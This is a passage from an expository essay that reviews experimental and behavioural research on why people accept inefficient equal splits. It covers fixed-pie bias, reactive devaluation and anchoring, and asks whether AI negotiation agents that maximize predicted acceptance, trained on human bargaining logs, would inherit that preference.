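The players did notice where the discs were. When there were two £5 discs, one near each base, 155 pairs agreed on £5 each, and in 135 of these each player took the nearer disc. Position also helped to decide who got more when an equal division was impossible. With a £6 disc near one base and a £5 disc near the other, 69% of pairs in the larger group took the nearer discs and 27% took the farther ones. With discs of £8 and £3, 43% took the nearer discs, 32% took the farther ones, and 24% ended with nothing. In related work on tacit bargaining, where players cannot communicate, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) concluded that unequal payoffs did not keep players from efficient outcomes, but that conflict over who should get the better share was a serious obstacle.

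In six other games, the cue pointed toward an equal deal that wasted money. For example, the table might have a £5 disc near each base and a £1 disc in the middle. If each player takes the nearest disc, they get £5 each and leave £1 behind. Isoni and colleagues compared each of these layouts with one that had all the discs in the middle column, so that position gave no guidance.

| Disc values (£) | Most equal efficient deal | Equal deal | Chose equal, no cue | Chose equal, cue toward it |
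|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 5 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 4, 2, 4 | 4/6 | 4/4 | 15.5% | 13.1% |
| 4, 3, 4 | 4/7 | 4/4 | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5/10 | 5/5 | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0% | 0% |
| 4, 2, 1, 4 | 5/6 | 4/4 | 0% | 0% |

The cue raised the share of pairs choosing the wasteful deal in only one of six games, from 5 pairs to 9 out of 84. The last row is the only one in which the efficient deal pays both players more. Isoni and colleagues ran that game in four layouts with 72 pairs each, and no pair chose 4/4.

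The software may have made equal deals slightly less common, because players had no button for proposing to leave a disc unclaimed and could only hint at it through their own claims. But cues also did not lead most players to abandon an equal deal that was efficient. In a game with six discs worth £10 in total, the layout suggested £3 for one player and £7 for the other, but no pair chose that split and 82% divided the money equally.

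This experiment suggests that people won't choose a deal over a visibly better one just because it stands out. It doesn't rule out that they would do so from habit, because a real habit, such as the groups' attachment to last year's arrangement, is a much stronger influence than a disc's position on a screen.

### An experiment in which half the pairs kept the worse deal

In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) gave pairs of people at the University of Bonn, most of them students, 10 minutes to divide four indivisible goods called A, B, C and D. Each combination of goods had a value for each player in an experimental currency (24 units to the euro), and both players could see both sets of values.

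In one problem, the players could divide the goods to get 45/45 or 46/75. Two groups of 24 pairs faced it. In one group, 14 of the 23 pairs that agreed chose 45/45, and in the other, 8 of 20 did. Altogether, 22 of the 43 agreements were on 45/45, which was worse for both players than 46/75. Another 19 were on 46/75, and 2 were on 66/40.

Herreiner and Puppe think the reason was the 29-unit gap between the players, since the one who got 46 gained only one unit, worth about 4 cents. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why so few pairs in East Anglia chose 40/40 over 40/120, even though 40/120 gave one person nothing extra and left a gap of 80 points.

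The way the experimenters presented the deals may explain some of the difference. Galeotti's subjects saw two or three deals, each with both payoffs side by side. In Bonn, each player's values appeared in a separate ranked list of 16 combinations. To find 46/75, a pair had to notice that A and D were worth 46 to one player and that the remaining goods, B and C, were worth 75 to the other. Some pairs may have seen that they could each get 45 and never found 46/75. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied the presentation while keeping the payoffs the same.

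Herreiner and Puppe propose that many people first look for the most equal division and take it if it is efficient. If it isn't, they move to a division that is better for both, unless that would create too much inequality. In the chat records, pairs often mentioned the equal division first and then either improved on it or stayed there. Unlike Chang's procedure, which starts the same way, Herreiner and Puppe's rule can stop at an inefficient division to avoid too much inequality.

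The rule fits 41 of the 43 agreements, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rule allows both 45/45 and 46/75. The choice between the two efficient deals is a better test. Pairs picked 46/75 much more often than 66/40, which would have left the second player worse off than at 45/45. Even pairs that rejected the equal division therefore seem to have used it as a reference point, though the higher total of 46/75 may also have helped. But the first part of the rule fails in Galeotti's data. When pairs chose between 50/50 and 40/120, only 32.1% took the equal deal, even though it was efficient.

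Other pairs in Bonn saw how each player ranked the combinations but not the exact payoffs. In eight of these problems, the division that came closest to equal ranks was Pareto-dominated, and pairs chose it in only 5 of 186 agreements. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that showing exact payoffs can hinder joint gains, because people can then measure how unequal a deal is. The two treatments used different problems, though, which may explain some of the difference. If the conclusion is right, an agent that wants people to see a better deal might show each person only their own side of it.

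### Choosing a deal and accepting one

These experiments support a narrower premise than the invented acceptance model assumes. When people can see the payoffs, fairness and salience influence which efficient deal they choose, but seldom make them keep a deal that is worse for both. The 45/45 problem is an exception, though the result may reflect how people read a table of payoffs as much as what they want.

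However, these people chose between deals, whereas an acceptance-maximizing agent shows them only one. The ultimatum game is closer to this situation. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing.

Some evidence suggests that exactly equal offers have a special appeal in this game. In *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, Güth, Huck and Müller (2001) found that proposers made fair offers less often when exactly equal splits were replaced with nearly equal ones that slightly favored either the proposer or the responder. If exact equality matters in this way, the evenness measure e is too smooth, because it drops by the same 0.1 for every day away from the even split, including the first.

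But the result concerns what people offer, not what others accept, and it may not be robust. *The Relevance of Relative Position in Ultimatum Games* reports an online attempt to replicate the result and a second experiment on 40 small ultimatum games. The data did not support the idea that the equal split is a focal point. They better fit an explanation based on the players' relative position, including a norm against "hyper-fair" offers, which give the responder the larger share.

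Offering people more money does not always make them more likely to accept, either. Some responders reject offers that favor them, and Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang (2004) tried to explain why in *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers*, using a video experiment in China. These refusals matter because the guarantee of efficiency relies on each person being more likely to accept as their own points increase.

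Even a few refusals could change what the agent proposes. If nobody would refuse 50/50 on its own, but the person due to get 60 would refuse 60/120 one time in 50, the agent would propose 50/50 every time, because its acceptance rate is 100% rather than 98%. Yet 60/120 would give the two people 58.8 and 117.6 points on average, counting the refusals, and 52 of the 56 pairs who saw both deals chose it.

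The refusal rate in this example is invented, because none of Galeotti's subjects saw 60/120 by itself. But the example shows how people can reliably prefer the better deal and still be slightly more likely to accept the worse one when they see each deal by itself.

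## Why do people overlook trades that would benefit both sides?

The pairs in Galeotti's experiment could see that 60/70 would pay both of them more than 50/50. In most negotiations, people know at best what a deal is worth to themselves. A car dealer may care more about the delivery date than the price, while the buyer cares more about the price. But *Emotions as Strategic Information* (Pietroni, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) points out that the dealer is unlikely to tell the buyer that price comes second.

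People who lack this information tend to assume that the other side wants the same things they do, and wants them just as much. If that were true, any gain for one side would be a loss for the other. Negotiation researchers call this assumption fixed-pie bias. It is sometimes correct, for example when two people are haggling over only the price of a piece of jewelry. But people also apply it to negotiations over several issues, where it is often wrong because the two sides have different priorities.

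*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) gives an example from the Cold War. Congressman Floyd Spence said of a proposed nuclear arms treaty that the Russians would accept it only if it served their interests, and that "if it is in their best interests, it can't be in our best interest." By that reasoning, the United States should have refused any treaty the Soviet Union was willing to sign.

Suppose the head of group A knows that a microscope day is worth 7 points to A and a technician day 3, but doesn't know B's values and assumes they match A's. The days then seem to be worth 100 points in total however the groups divide them, so every point for B looks like a point lost to A. The head of group B makes the same mistake with B's values of 3 and 7.

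| Package | Real points (A/B) | As A's head sees it | As B's head sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Full trade | 70/70 | 70/30 | 30/70 |
| Reverse of the full trade | 30/30 | 30/70 | 70/30 |

Each head judges their own group's points correctly and would like the full trade, but wrongly thinks the other group would lose 20 points, so neither suggests it. Their pessimism would be reasonable if the loss were real, since Galeotti's pairs nearly always kept an equal deal when leaving it would have made one person lose 40 points.

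### How common is the belief, and what changes it?

In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found in two studies that most people began negotiating with the expectation that the other side's interests were completely opposed to their own. Many then discovered, usually within the first few minutes, that both sides could gain, and those who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), they concluded that a novice's mistaken belief need not do any harm if the novice drops it early.

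We can't tell from these comparisons how much of the extra profit came from dropping the belief, because an attentive negotiator might both learn sooner and bargain better for other reasons. To address this, De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000), in *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, experimentally changed people's motivation by making some negotiators, but not others, accountable for how they negotiated. In face-to-face bargaining, accountability weakened the fixed-pie belief and produced more agreements with mutually beneficial trades. In a second experiment, which held the exchange of information constant, accountable negotiators still revised their beliefs. So the bias seems to depend partly on how carefully people think about what they learn, as well as on how much they are told.

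People can also pick up the other side's priorities from hints. Pietroni and colleagues asked 98 students in Amsterdam to play someone selling a computer, who had to agree with a buyer on the quality of its hard disk and monitor. The best outcome on the disk was worth 33 points to the seller, and the best outcome on the monitor was worth 17. The students saw only their own points. They thought the buyer was another student, but a computer program sent the replies, which expressed anger or happiness about each part of the seller's offer.

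When the buyer was happy about the disk offer and angry about the monitor offer, the students' fixed-pie belief weakened and they did more to trade one issue against the other. The opposite pattern strengthened the belief, because it suggested that the buyer also cared most about the disk. A second experiment had the same results using pictures of angry and happy faces instead of written replies. Pietroni and colleagues stopped the negotiation in the first experiment after four rounds, so it measured people's beliefs and demands rather than the deals they would have signed.

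The number of people, the number of sides and the subject of the dispute also matter. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that joint profit was higher when at least one side was a team instead of a single person. Teams exchanged more information and judged the other side's interests more accurately, although teams of friends did worse at this than teams of people who weren't friends. In *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020) found stronger fixed-pie beliefs in negotiations between two parties than in those with more. Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen (2000) found in *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* that the belief was stronger when people negotiated about their interests than when they disagreed about ideas. Two laboratory heads dividing up equipment are therefore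 in a setting that favors the belief.

### When both sides want the same thing

Sometimes people compromise on an issue where they don't disagree. Suppose the two groups also have to choose a day for servicing the microscope. Friday is worth 10 points to each group, Wednesday 5 and Monday nothing. If each head assumes that the other wants Monday, they may settle on Wednesday as a fair compromise, which gives each group 5 points less than Friday would. The assumption that the other side's preference on an issue must conflict with one's own is called incompatibility bias.

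Leigh Thompson, a psychologist who studies negotiation, had pairs of people negotiate over eight issues in a simulation. Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of the issues. According to Bazerman, 39% of pairs still failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. People who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side.

Both groups in the microscope example want more of each resource, but fixed-pie bias leads them to misjudge how much the other group cares about each one. Incompatibility bias leads them to misjudge which service day the other group prefers. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors were unrelated, so a negotiator who avoids one may still make the other. Either error is enough to make a package inefficient. If the groups discover the full trade but service the microscope on Wednesday, they get 75 points each instead of the 80 they would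 have got with Friday.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, pooled 32 experiments on agreements that left both people worse off than another readily available agreement would have. They concluded that such agreements are widespread. People sometimes settled for them even when they knew their interests were compatible, so better information may not be enough to prevent them.

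### Would people refuse a trade that someone else found?

In most of these experiments, people had to find the trade themselves, whereas an acceptance-maximizing agent searches on their behalf. It could show both heads the full trade, and each would see their own group's points rise from 50 to 70. A head who was sure of those points and cared about nothing else would prefer the trade, even if they believed it left the other group with 30. Fixed-pie bias therefore explains why people don't propose a trade, but it alone doesn't explain why they would prefer the even split when an agent proposes both.

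One possibility is that they don't want to take advantage of the other side. Suppose each head's acceptance score is

z = −2 + 0.04 × own points − 0.025 × apparent gap

where the apparent gap is the difference between the two groups' points as that head sees them. The weights are again invented. The even split has no apparent gap, so it scores z = 0, and both groups accept it with probability 25%. Each head sees the full trade as 70 points for their own group and 30 for the other, a gap of 40. Its score is −2 + 2.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the probability that both accept is about 20%. The agent proposes the even split, because each head's score is highest when their own group gets exactly 50 points.

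If both heads see the real points, the gap in the full trade disappears, its score rises to 0.8, and the chance that both accept becomes 47.6%. The agent would then propose the full trade instead of the even split. The heads' values and their dislike of inequality haven't changed. When they couldn't see each other's points, they were willing to give up 20 points each to avoid an inequality that didn't exist.

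This explanation depends on people being willing to turn down an advantage. Some responders in ultimatum games do reject offers that favor them, but such people may be rare among laboratory heads competing for equipment.

Distrust is another possibility, and it can affect people who care only about their own side. The head of a laboratory may have only a rough idea of what a microscope day is worth, and may take the other side's enthusiasm as a sign that the deal is worse than it looks. Spence reasoned about the treaty in this way. Suppose A's head estimates that the full trade is worth 70 points to A, then learns that it is also worth 70 to B. If the pie were fixed at 100, only 30 points would be left for A. A head who gives the first figure 80% of the weight and the second 20% will value the trade at

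0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 points

That is still more than 50, and the suspicion would need more than half the weight to make the full trade look worse than the even split. But less suspicion can be enough if the heads also mildly prefer visible evenness, the earlier measure that depends only on how the days are divided. An evenness weight of 0.5 did not change the proposal when both heads trusted their own estimates, because the full trade still scored 0.8 against 0.5. With 20% of the weight on suspicion, the full trade scores −2 + 0.04 × 62 = 0.48, while the even split stays at 0.5. If both heads reason this way, the agent proposes the even split.

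Hidden payoffs can therefore reverse a choice that people would make easily if they could see them.

### Does it matter who proposes the deal?

People also tend to value a proposal less because the other side offered it, which is called reactive devaluation. In a 1990 study by the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, which Bazerman describes, interviewers asked people how favorable an arms reduction proposal was to the United States and to the Soviet Union. They told one group that the proposal came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, which was true, and led the other group to believe that it came from President Ronald Reagan.

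People judged the same terms differently depending on whether they thought the proposal was Gorbachev's or Reagan's. Among those who thought it was Gorbachev's, 56% said it strongly favored the Soviet Union, 28% said it favored both sides equally and 16% said it favored the United States. Among those who thought it was Reagan's, 27% said it favored the Soviet Union, 45% said it favored both sides equally and 27% said it favored the United States.

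The respondents may have been reasonable, since few of them would have known much about nuclear arsenals and the Soviet government was unlikely to propose something that hurt its own side. A neutral agent has no such stake in the outcome, so its proposals should arouse less of this suspicion. American students did rate an arms control proposal higher when it was presented as one of several possible agreements than when it was attributed to Gorbachev.

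Neutrality may not remove the suspicion entirely, though. If A's head believes in a fixed pie and knows that the agent looks for packages the other side will accept, A's head will see the agent's choice of this package as a bad sign. It would be a worse sign if the agent showed A the package only after B had accepted it.

Some people may also have rated the Gorbachev proposal lower because they disliked giving the Soviet Union anything it wanted. A neutral proposer doesn't remove this objection, since the other side gains just as much from the deal. A third reason for devaluing an offer is the hope of a better one, since an opponent who offers this much might be willing to offer more. A mediator's proposal encourages this hope less, as long as it doesn't reveal what the other side has already agreed to.

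*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes another experiment that is harder to explain in any of these ways. Undergraduates imagined that they had done unpaid research for a professor, who relied on it for an article that a journal accepted. The professor could reward them with $900 or with credit as a co-author. Students who heard that the professor had offered one of these rewards preferred the other.

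The students could learn nothing from the professor's choice about what money or credit was worth to them. In one version, they also had no reason to dislike or distrust the professor. It seems that a reward can become less attractive simply because someone has offered it. If so, a neutral agent's proposals would also become less attractive when offered.

But a lower rating for every proposal wouldn't necessarily change which package the agent proposes. If reactive devaluation took 0.5 off each head's score for both the full trade and the even split, both would be less likely to be accepted, but their order would stay the same. The order changes only if the full trade loses more. That is plausible because an even split is easy to check and leaves little room for a hidden catch, while people offered a trade may wonder why the other side wants it. The arms control and professor experiments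 didn't compare even splits with trades, so they don't show whether trades lose more.

Considering an unfamiliar trade is less risky when both sides already have an agreement. The negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa recommended that people first sign an agreement and then ask a third party to look for one that is better for both. If either side rejects the new proposal, the original agreement stands. Groups A and B could sign the even split and then consider the full trade, knowing that a refusal would leave them with 50 points each instead of 0. Bazerman also recommends this procedure, but gives no figures on how often people accept the improved deal.

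### How people react to trades in practice

Some direct evidence shows how people respond to proposed trades, although it comes from offers one side made to the other. In *Initial Perceptions in Negotiations*, Moran and Ritov (2002) gave inexperienced negotiators a hypothetical negotiation and an opening offer. Some offers traded a low-priority issue for a high-priority one, and others did not.

The trade offers led to higher combined profits, though the people who received them did not necessarily find them more attractive, and the offers didn't seem to weaken their belief in a fixed pie. People based their counteroffers on the terms in front of them, issue by issue, an effect known as anchoring. If A opened by asking for eight microscope days and offering eight technician days, B might counter by offering seven microscope days and asking for nine technician days, without realizing that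 the two groups had different priorities.

This is encouraging for a negotiator who can exchange offers, but less so for an agent that makes one proposal and asks for a yes or no. Anchoring works through counteroffers, which the agent's users can't make.

Johnson and Gratch (2020), in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, analyzed negotiations in which 232 people, each playing a job applicant, bargained with a computer program playing the manager. They had seven minutes to agree on salary, bonus, stock options and vacation, and each side knew only how many points the terms were worth to itself. On salary and stock options, one side's gain was the other's loss. Raising the bonus one step gave the applicant 3 points and took 1 from the manager, while cutting vacation one step gave the manager 3 points and took 1 from the applicant. Making both changes therefore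 left each side 2 points better off.

One version of the program revealed as little as possible about its priorities by keeping the levels it offered on the four issues close together. Another revealed its priorities by asking for the most on its high-priority issues and conceding on the others. The revealing offers raised the average joint score from 102.3 to 106.2, and the applicants' own average from 36.3 to 40.8. Yet the applicants who received them were worse at judging the program's preferences.

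The applicants weren't always happier, either. Some versions of the program estimated an applicant's priorities only from what the applicant said, while others also used the applicant's offers. When the program used only statements, revealing offers brought applicants the most points, but their satisfaction was 4.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.65 for the less revealing offers. Across both methods, however, the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant.

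Johnson and Gratch suggest that people might reject these beneficial offers because they don't understand how the program arrived at them. This is close to what the argument about acceptance-maximizing agents requires, but the experiment measured satisfaction with the outcome, and someone can be less satisfied with a deal and still accept it. The program was also negotiating against the applicant, which may have made its offers seem more suspicious than a mediator's would. Johnson and Gratch propose that the program explain its reasoning, for instance by telling applicants that they have been conceding vacation days and asking whether they value vacation less. They did not test whether such explanations would make people more willing to accept the trade.

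## Would a model trained on human decisions learn the same preference for familiar splits?

A model trained on people's answers can learn any preference that shaped those answers, including one for familiar or even-looking deals. A log records whether the head of group A said yes or no, but not why. If A's head rejects the full trade because B's enthusiasm looks suspicious, the entry is the same as if the trade were worth too little to A. After enough of these entries, the model will predict a low chance of acceptance for trades, and the agent will propose them less often.

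*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016), a review of bargaining programs that negotiated with people, gives some evidence that people's answers to offers depend on more than points. In negotiations over a job offer and over tobacco control, people seemed to "put more weight on the content of the offer than on its value". The tendency was clearer in the job negotiation, which people could more easily imagine themselves in. But this is an impression from the logs, not a measured effect, and people can care about the content of a deal without wanting it to be even.

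### When the log has few records of the better deal

Logs of human bargaining may also contain too few efficient deals. Kraus reports that in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, the two sides' combined utility was higher when a program played one side than when people played both. The program always proposed efficient deals, while pairs of people sometimes reached inefficient ones.

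Suppose a log covers many pairs of laboratories in the same position as A and B, and an acceptance means that both heads said yes. Pairs accepted the even split 720 times out of 900 and the full trade 8 times out of 10. Both rates are 80%, but ten answers are weak evidence of the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to measure this uncertainty. If p is the observed rate and n is the number of proposals, the 95% interval has the two ends

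(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Package | Accepted | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 720 of 900 | 80% | 77.3% to 82.5% |
| Full trade | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49.0% to 94.3% |

A cautious developer might rank packages by the lower end of the interval, so that a few lucky acceptances can't put a bad package first. The agent then proposes the even split, although the log contains no evidence that people like the trade less.

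More records could correct this. If pairs had accepted the full trade 45 times out of 50, the lower end of its interval would be 78.6%, and the agent would switch to it. But the agent won't collect those records while it keeps proposing the even split. After another 1,000 even splits accepted at the same rate, the lower end for the even split would rise to 78.1%, while the full trade would still have only ten records and a lower end of 49.0%.

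Ranking by the upper end would instead lead the agent to propose the full trade and learn more about it, at the risk of more refusals if the trade proved unpopular.

The bargaining program in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* has safeguards that also favor familiar offers. It evaluates only demands for 35% to 60% of the total, plus the offer from its fixed rule, and it departs from that rule only if the estimated gain exceeds a set margin. These limits are sensible when data are scarce, but they make unusual offers harder to discover.

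More data won't change the agent's proposal if people really are less willing to accept the trade. Suppose distrust lowers the trade's true acceptance rate to 60%. After 900 proposals and 540 acceptances, the 95% interval runs from 56.8% to 63.2%. The agent now predicts acceptance accurately and has a stronger reason to propose the even split. To change the proposal, someone would have to give people better information before they answer, or give the agent a different goal.

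One such goal is to maximize the expected number of points. The even split gives each group 0.8 × 50 = 40 points on average, and the distrusted trade gives 0.6 × 70 = 42. An agent with this goal would therefore propose the trade despite the distrust.

Weighting by points also helps with the small sample, but only after more records come in. If the agent multiplies the lower end of each package's acceptance interval by its points, the even split still scores higher, 38.6 to 34.3. Once the trade had been accepted 16 times in 20, it would score higher. An agent that ranked by the lower end alone would still propose the even split, because when two packages have the same observed acceptance rate, the one with more records has the higher lower end. But to weight by points, the agent has to know or estimate them.

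### Packages unlike any in the log

Even if a log contains no full trades, the model will predict an acceptance probability for one by extending the pattern it fitted to other packages.

Suppose people slightly prefer exact equality but otherwise judge a package by their own points. Each head's score is −2 + 0.04 × points, plus 0.4 for the even split. The log contains only even splits and packages one swap away, and the model's only feature is the number of swaps.

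The even split scores 0.4, and the package one swap away, worth 54 points to each group, scores 0.16. A straight line through these two scores falls by 0.24 per swap and reaches −0.8 at the full trade, five swaps from the even split. The model is right about every package in the log, but from this line it predicts that each group will accept the full trade, the best package, with probability 31%. The trade actually scores 0.8, so each group would accept it 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the even split.

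A decision tree would make a smaller error here. It would put the full trade in the same category as the package one swap away and predict 54%. That is still below 60%, so the agent would propose the even split with this model too.

Extrapolation has led to poor predictions in practice. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict what AI bargaining agents would offer. For some agents, the predictions were extreme in a few settings, and the overall fit was worse than that of a constant prediction equal to the agent's average offer. A regression model that predicts people's acceptances can fail in the same way.

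An agent can fill some gaps in its log by assuming that people accept anything better than what they have already accepted. Lin and Kraus, in *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate with Humans?*, describe a program that did this in the ultimatum game. When a person accepted an offer, the program treated higher offers as accepted too, and when a person refused one, it treated lower offers as refused. (It allowed for some exceptions.)

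An agent that knew the points could reason the same way about groups A and B. If both heads accept an even split worth 50 points each, the agent could assume they would also accept a trade worth 70 points each. That seems a reasonable starting point, but the assumption would be wrong for heads who suspect a catch.

### Where the candidates come from

An agent that negotiates by message can't list every possible offer, so a developer may train one model to write offers as people do and use the acceptance model to choose among them. If people propose the full trade once in 200 offers and the agent draws 20 offers, the full trade will be among them only about 10% of the time.

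A model can also learn to negotiate by imitating another program instead of a person. A program in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) learned what to offer from games that another program had played against itself. A second version also used a classifier to predict whether to accept the other side's offer, and accepted when the predicted probability was at least 50%. Such programs may avoid human tendencies, but they can pick up those of the program they copy.

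### What earlier agents did with acceptance models

Researchers have been building agents with models of human acceptance for more than twenty years, mostly to increase the agents' own payoffs. *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) used Colored Trails, a board game in which players need tiles of certain colors to reach a goal square. One player proposes an exchange of tiles and the other accepts or refuses. Gal and colleagues recorded 192 games among 32 people and fitted logistic acceptance models to the responses, with different weights for different types of people.

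The models had four features: the responder's gain from the exchange, the two players' joint gain, how far the responder's final score exceeded the other player's, and how much more the responder gained than the other player. All four depend only on the players' scores, so the models could learn that people dislike unequal outcomes, but not that people like exchanges in which both players give the same number of tiles.

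This choice of features rules out only some of the ways an agent can end up with an inefficient deal. If the lead matters more to the responder than the joint gain, the proposer's gain can make a deal less acceptable, as A's training course did for group B.

Gal and colleagues' agent proposed the exchange with the highest expected score for itself, rather than the one most likely to be accepted. It used the same calculation as in Bo's restaurant example. The agent did better than human players and two programs based on game theory.

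Better predictions of acceptance can benefit both sides. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, found that better models of people produced more successful agents for Colored Trails. According to Lin and Kraus, Ficici and Pfeffer's agent did well in both offers accepted and its own earnings, and the other players also scored high.

The QOAgent, which Lin and Kraus also review, negotiated over several issues at once. It used the other side's behavior to judge which of a fixed list of possible preferences fit that side best. It chose offers by a rule that took both sides' utilities into account and did not maximize expected payoff. Joint utility was higher when the QOAgent took part than when two people negotiated. A later version, the KBAgent, estimated the chance of acceptance from a small database of past negotiations, and Kraus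 reports that it earned more than the QOAgent.

*Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* (Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues) shows how an agent should use acceptance probabilities to maximize its expected payoff. With one offer left, the calculation is the same as Bo's without a fallback. With several offers left, the agent should plan the whole sequence and start with the package it values most.

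Suppose such an agent asks for a share x of a pie, and the other side accepts with probability 1 − x. With a single offer, the agent's expected share, x(1 − x), is highest when it asks for half. With two offers, it should ask for 62.5% first and for half if the other side refuses. An agent that maximized the probability of acceptance would ask for nothing, because the other side is certain to accept that.

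The order of proposals would matter for groups A and B too. In the first acceptance model, with a weight of 2 on evenness, both groups accept the full trade with probability 47.6% and the even split with probability 77.6%. Suppose the agent can make two proposals, and refusing the first doesn't affect the answers to the second. The groups then reach a deal 88% of the time in either order. Each group averages 53.6 points if the agent proposes the full trade first, but only 46.3 if it starts with the even split, as an agent that always leads with the package most likely to be accepted would.

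A bargaining program in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also maximizes its expected payoff. It assumes that other players accept any trade that leaves them better off, if they have the chips for it, so its predictions don't depend on fairness or familiarity.

Trying to win acceptance can even move an agent's offers toward the efficient frontier. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) describes an agent that has several offers worth the same to it and can propose the one that is best for the other side, which makes agreement more likely. This works only if the other side is more likely to accept offers it values more and the agent can estimate the other side's preferences. Half of the entrants in a competition discussed in the paper did not try to estimate those preferences and chose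 among these offers at random.

The agent in *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimizer to find offers that score well for itself and, to a varying degree, for its partner. It then chooses among them by a weighted sum of how likely the partner is to accept and how well the offer fits a bargaining tactic. A language model playing the partner estimates the likelihood of acceptance, so the agent doesn't learn it from a log of human answers. Kwon, Hae and colleagues chose this design partly because they think agents trained on human negotiations inherit people's limitations.

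### Do agents trained on human negotiations reach worse deals?

The evidence for that view is mixed. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of online workers divide books, hats and balls by chat. Each person's values for the whole set added up to 10 points, neither could see the other's values, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. They collected 5,808 conversations and trained a model to write what a person would write next.

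They then compared this imitation model with versions designed to score points. One version was trained against a copy of the imitation model, with its own score as the reward. Another used rollouts, which meant it drew ten possible messages from the imitation model, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. A third combined the two methods. The table shows the results against people, with the original human pairs for comparison. The last column is the product of the two before it.

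| Negotiator | Reached agreement | Efficient share of agreements | Efficient agreements, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 66.2% | 50.6% |
| Reward training | 67.3% | 69.1% | 46.5% |
| Rollouts | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47.1% |
| Two people | 80.1% | 76.9% | 61.6% |

Of the four programs, the imitation model reached agreement most often, but its agreements were the least likely to be efficient. They were also efficient less often than the deals made by the people it imitated, so bias in the human data can't fully explain this. When the imitation model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agreement rate rose to 87.9%, but only 49.6% of the deals were efficient. Lewis and colleagues describe the model as too willing to compromise.

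They also point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. Suppose people accept an offer 40% of the time, always with the word "deal", and otherwise make one of 60 equally common counteroffers. Each counteroffer then has a 1% chance, so "deal" is the most likely message even though people keep bargaining 60% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely message will therefore settle too early.

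Rollouts raised the efficient share from 66.2% to 78.3%, even though the imitation model still wrote every candidate message. The gain came from choosing among these human-like candidates by expected score, so the candidates were evidently good enough to allow better deals. But the programs that optimized for points also bargained harder, and people often preferred no deal to giving in. Across all conversations, including those that ended without a deal, only the version that used rollouts alone reached efficient deals more often than the imitation model.

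In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) used the same game but found that imitation led to efficient deals more often than reward training did. They worried that online workers rush through easy negotiations, so they trained their agents on an especially repetitive selection of the human conversations. The imitation model became passive and scored lower than its partners, while the reward-trained model repeated unfair demands until its partner gave in.

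This result is evidence against the idea that training on human data must produce inefficient deals, although the experiment didn't test that idea directly. The repetitive selection was less varied than the full set of conversations but had a similar share of efficient deals, so the experiment didn't test what happens when efficient deals are rare. A passive agent can also reach efficient deals by giving everything away, since "A takes everything" is efficient. Passivity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the imitation model also reached the highest possible joint score in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for reward training.

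The experiment also addressed unfamiliar offers. A reward-trained agent learns by practicing against a partner that imitates people. If the agent tries something missing from the human data, the partner's response is a poor guide to how a person would react. Kwon and colleagues therefore picked the conversations least likely according to the partner's model, had an expert continue them, and retrained the partner on the results. The expert was simulated by another imitation model trained on the full set of conversations.

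The agent trained this way scored higher than one that alternated reward training with imitation, and it reached efficient deals more often than one trained on reward alone. Tests with 101 people gave similar results. Kwon and colleagues concluded that returning regularly to the original human data can reinforce the biases in that data.

The microscope agent could do the equivalent by deliberately proposing some full trades and recording the answers. This would narrow the wide interval around 8 acceptances in 10, but it would not remove any distrust behind the refusals. Unfamiliar packages also aren't always good choices. When Kwon and colleagues started from more varied data, choosing conversations at random worked better than choosing the most unusual ones.

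They also tried giving the agent a bonus for each efficient deal. Agreement became more common, but a smaller share of the deals were efficient. They suspect that the all-or-nothing bonus gave the agent too little guidance about how to improve.

None of these experiments tested how close an agent's deals come to the efficient frontier when it proposes the package with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. A short search found no other study that did. The imitation models come closest, but they predict what a person would say next rather than what two people would accept.

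## Do current AI negotiators reach agreement without reaching efficiency?

Language models that bargain with each other nearly always reach a deal, but in several recent tests most of the deals were inefficient. In one test, however, the best models created more joint value than business school students did.

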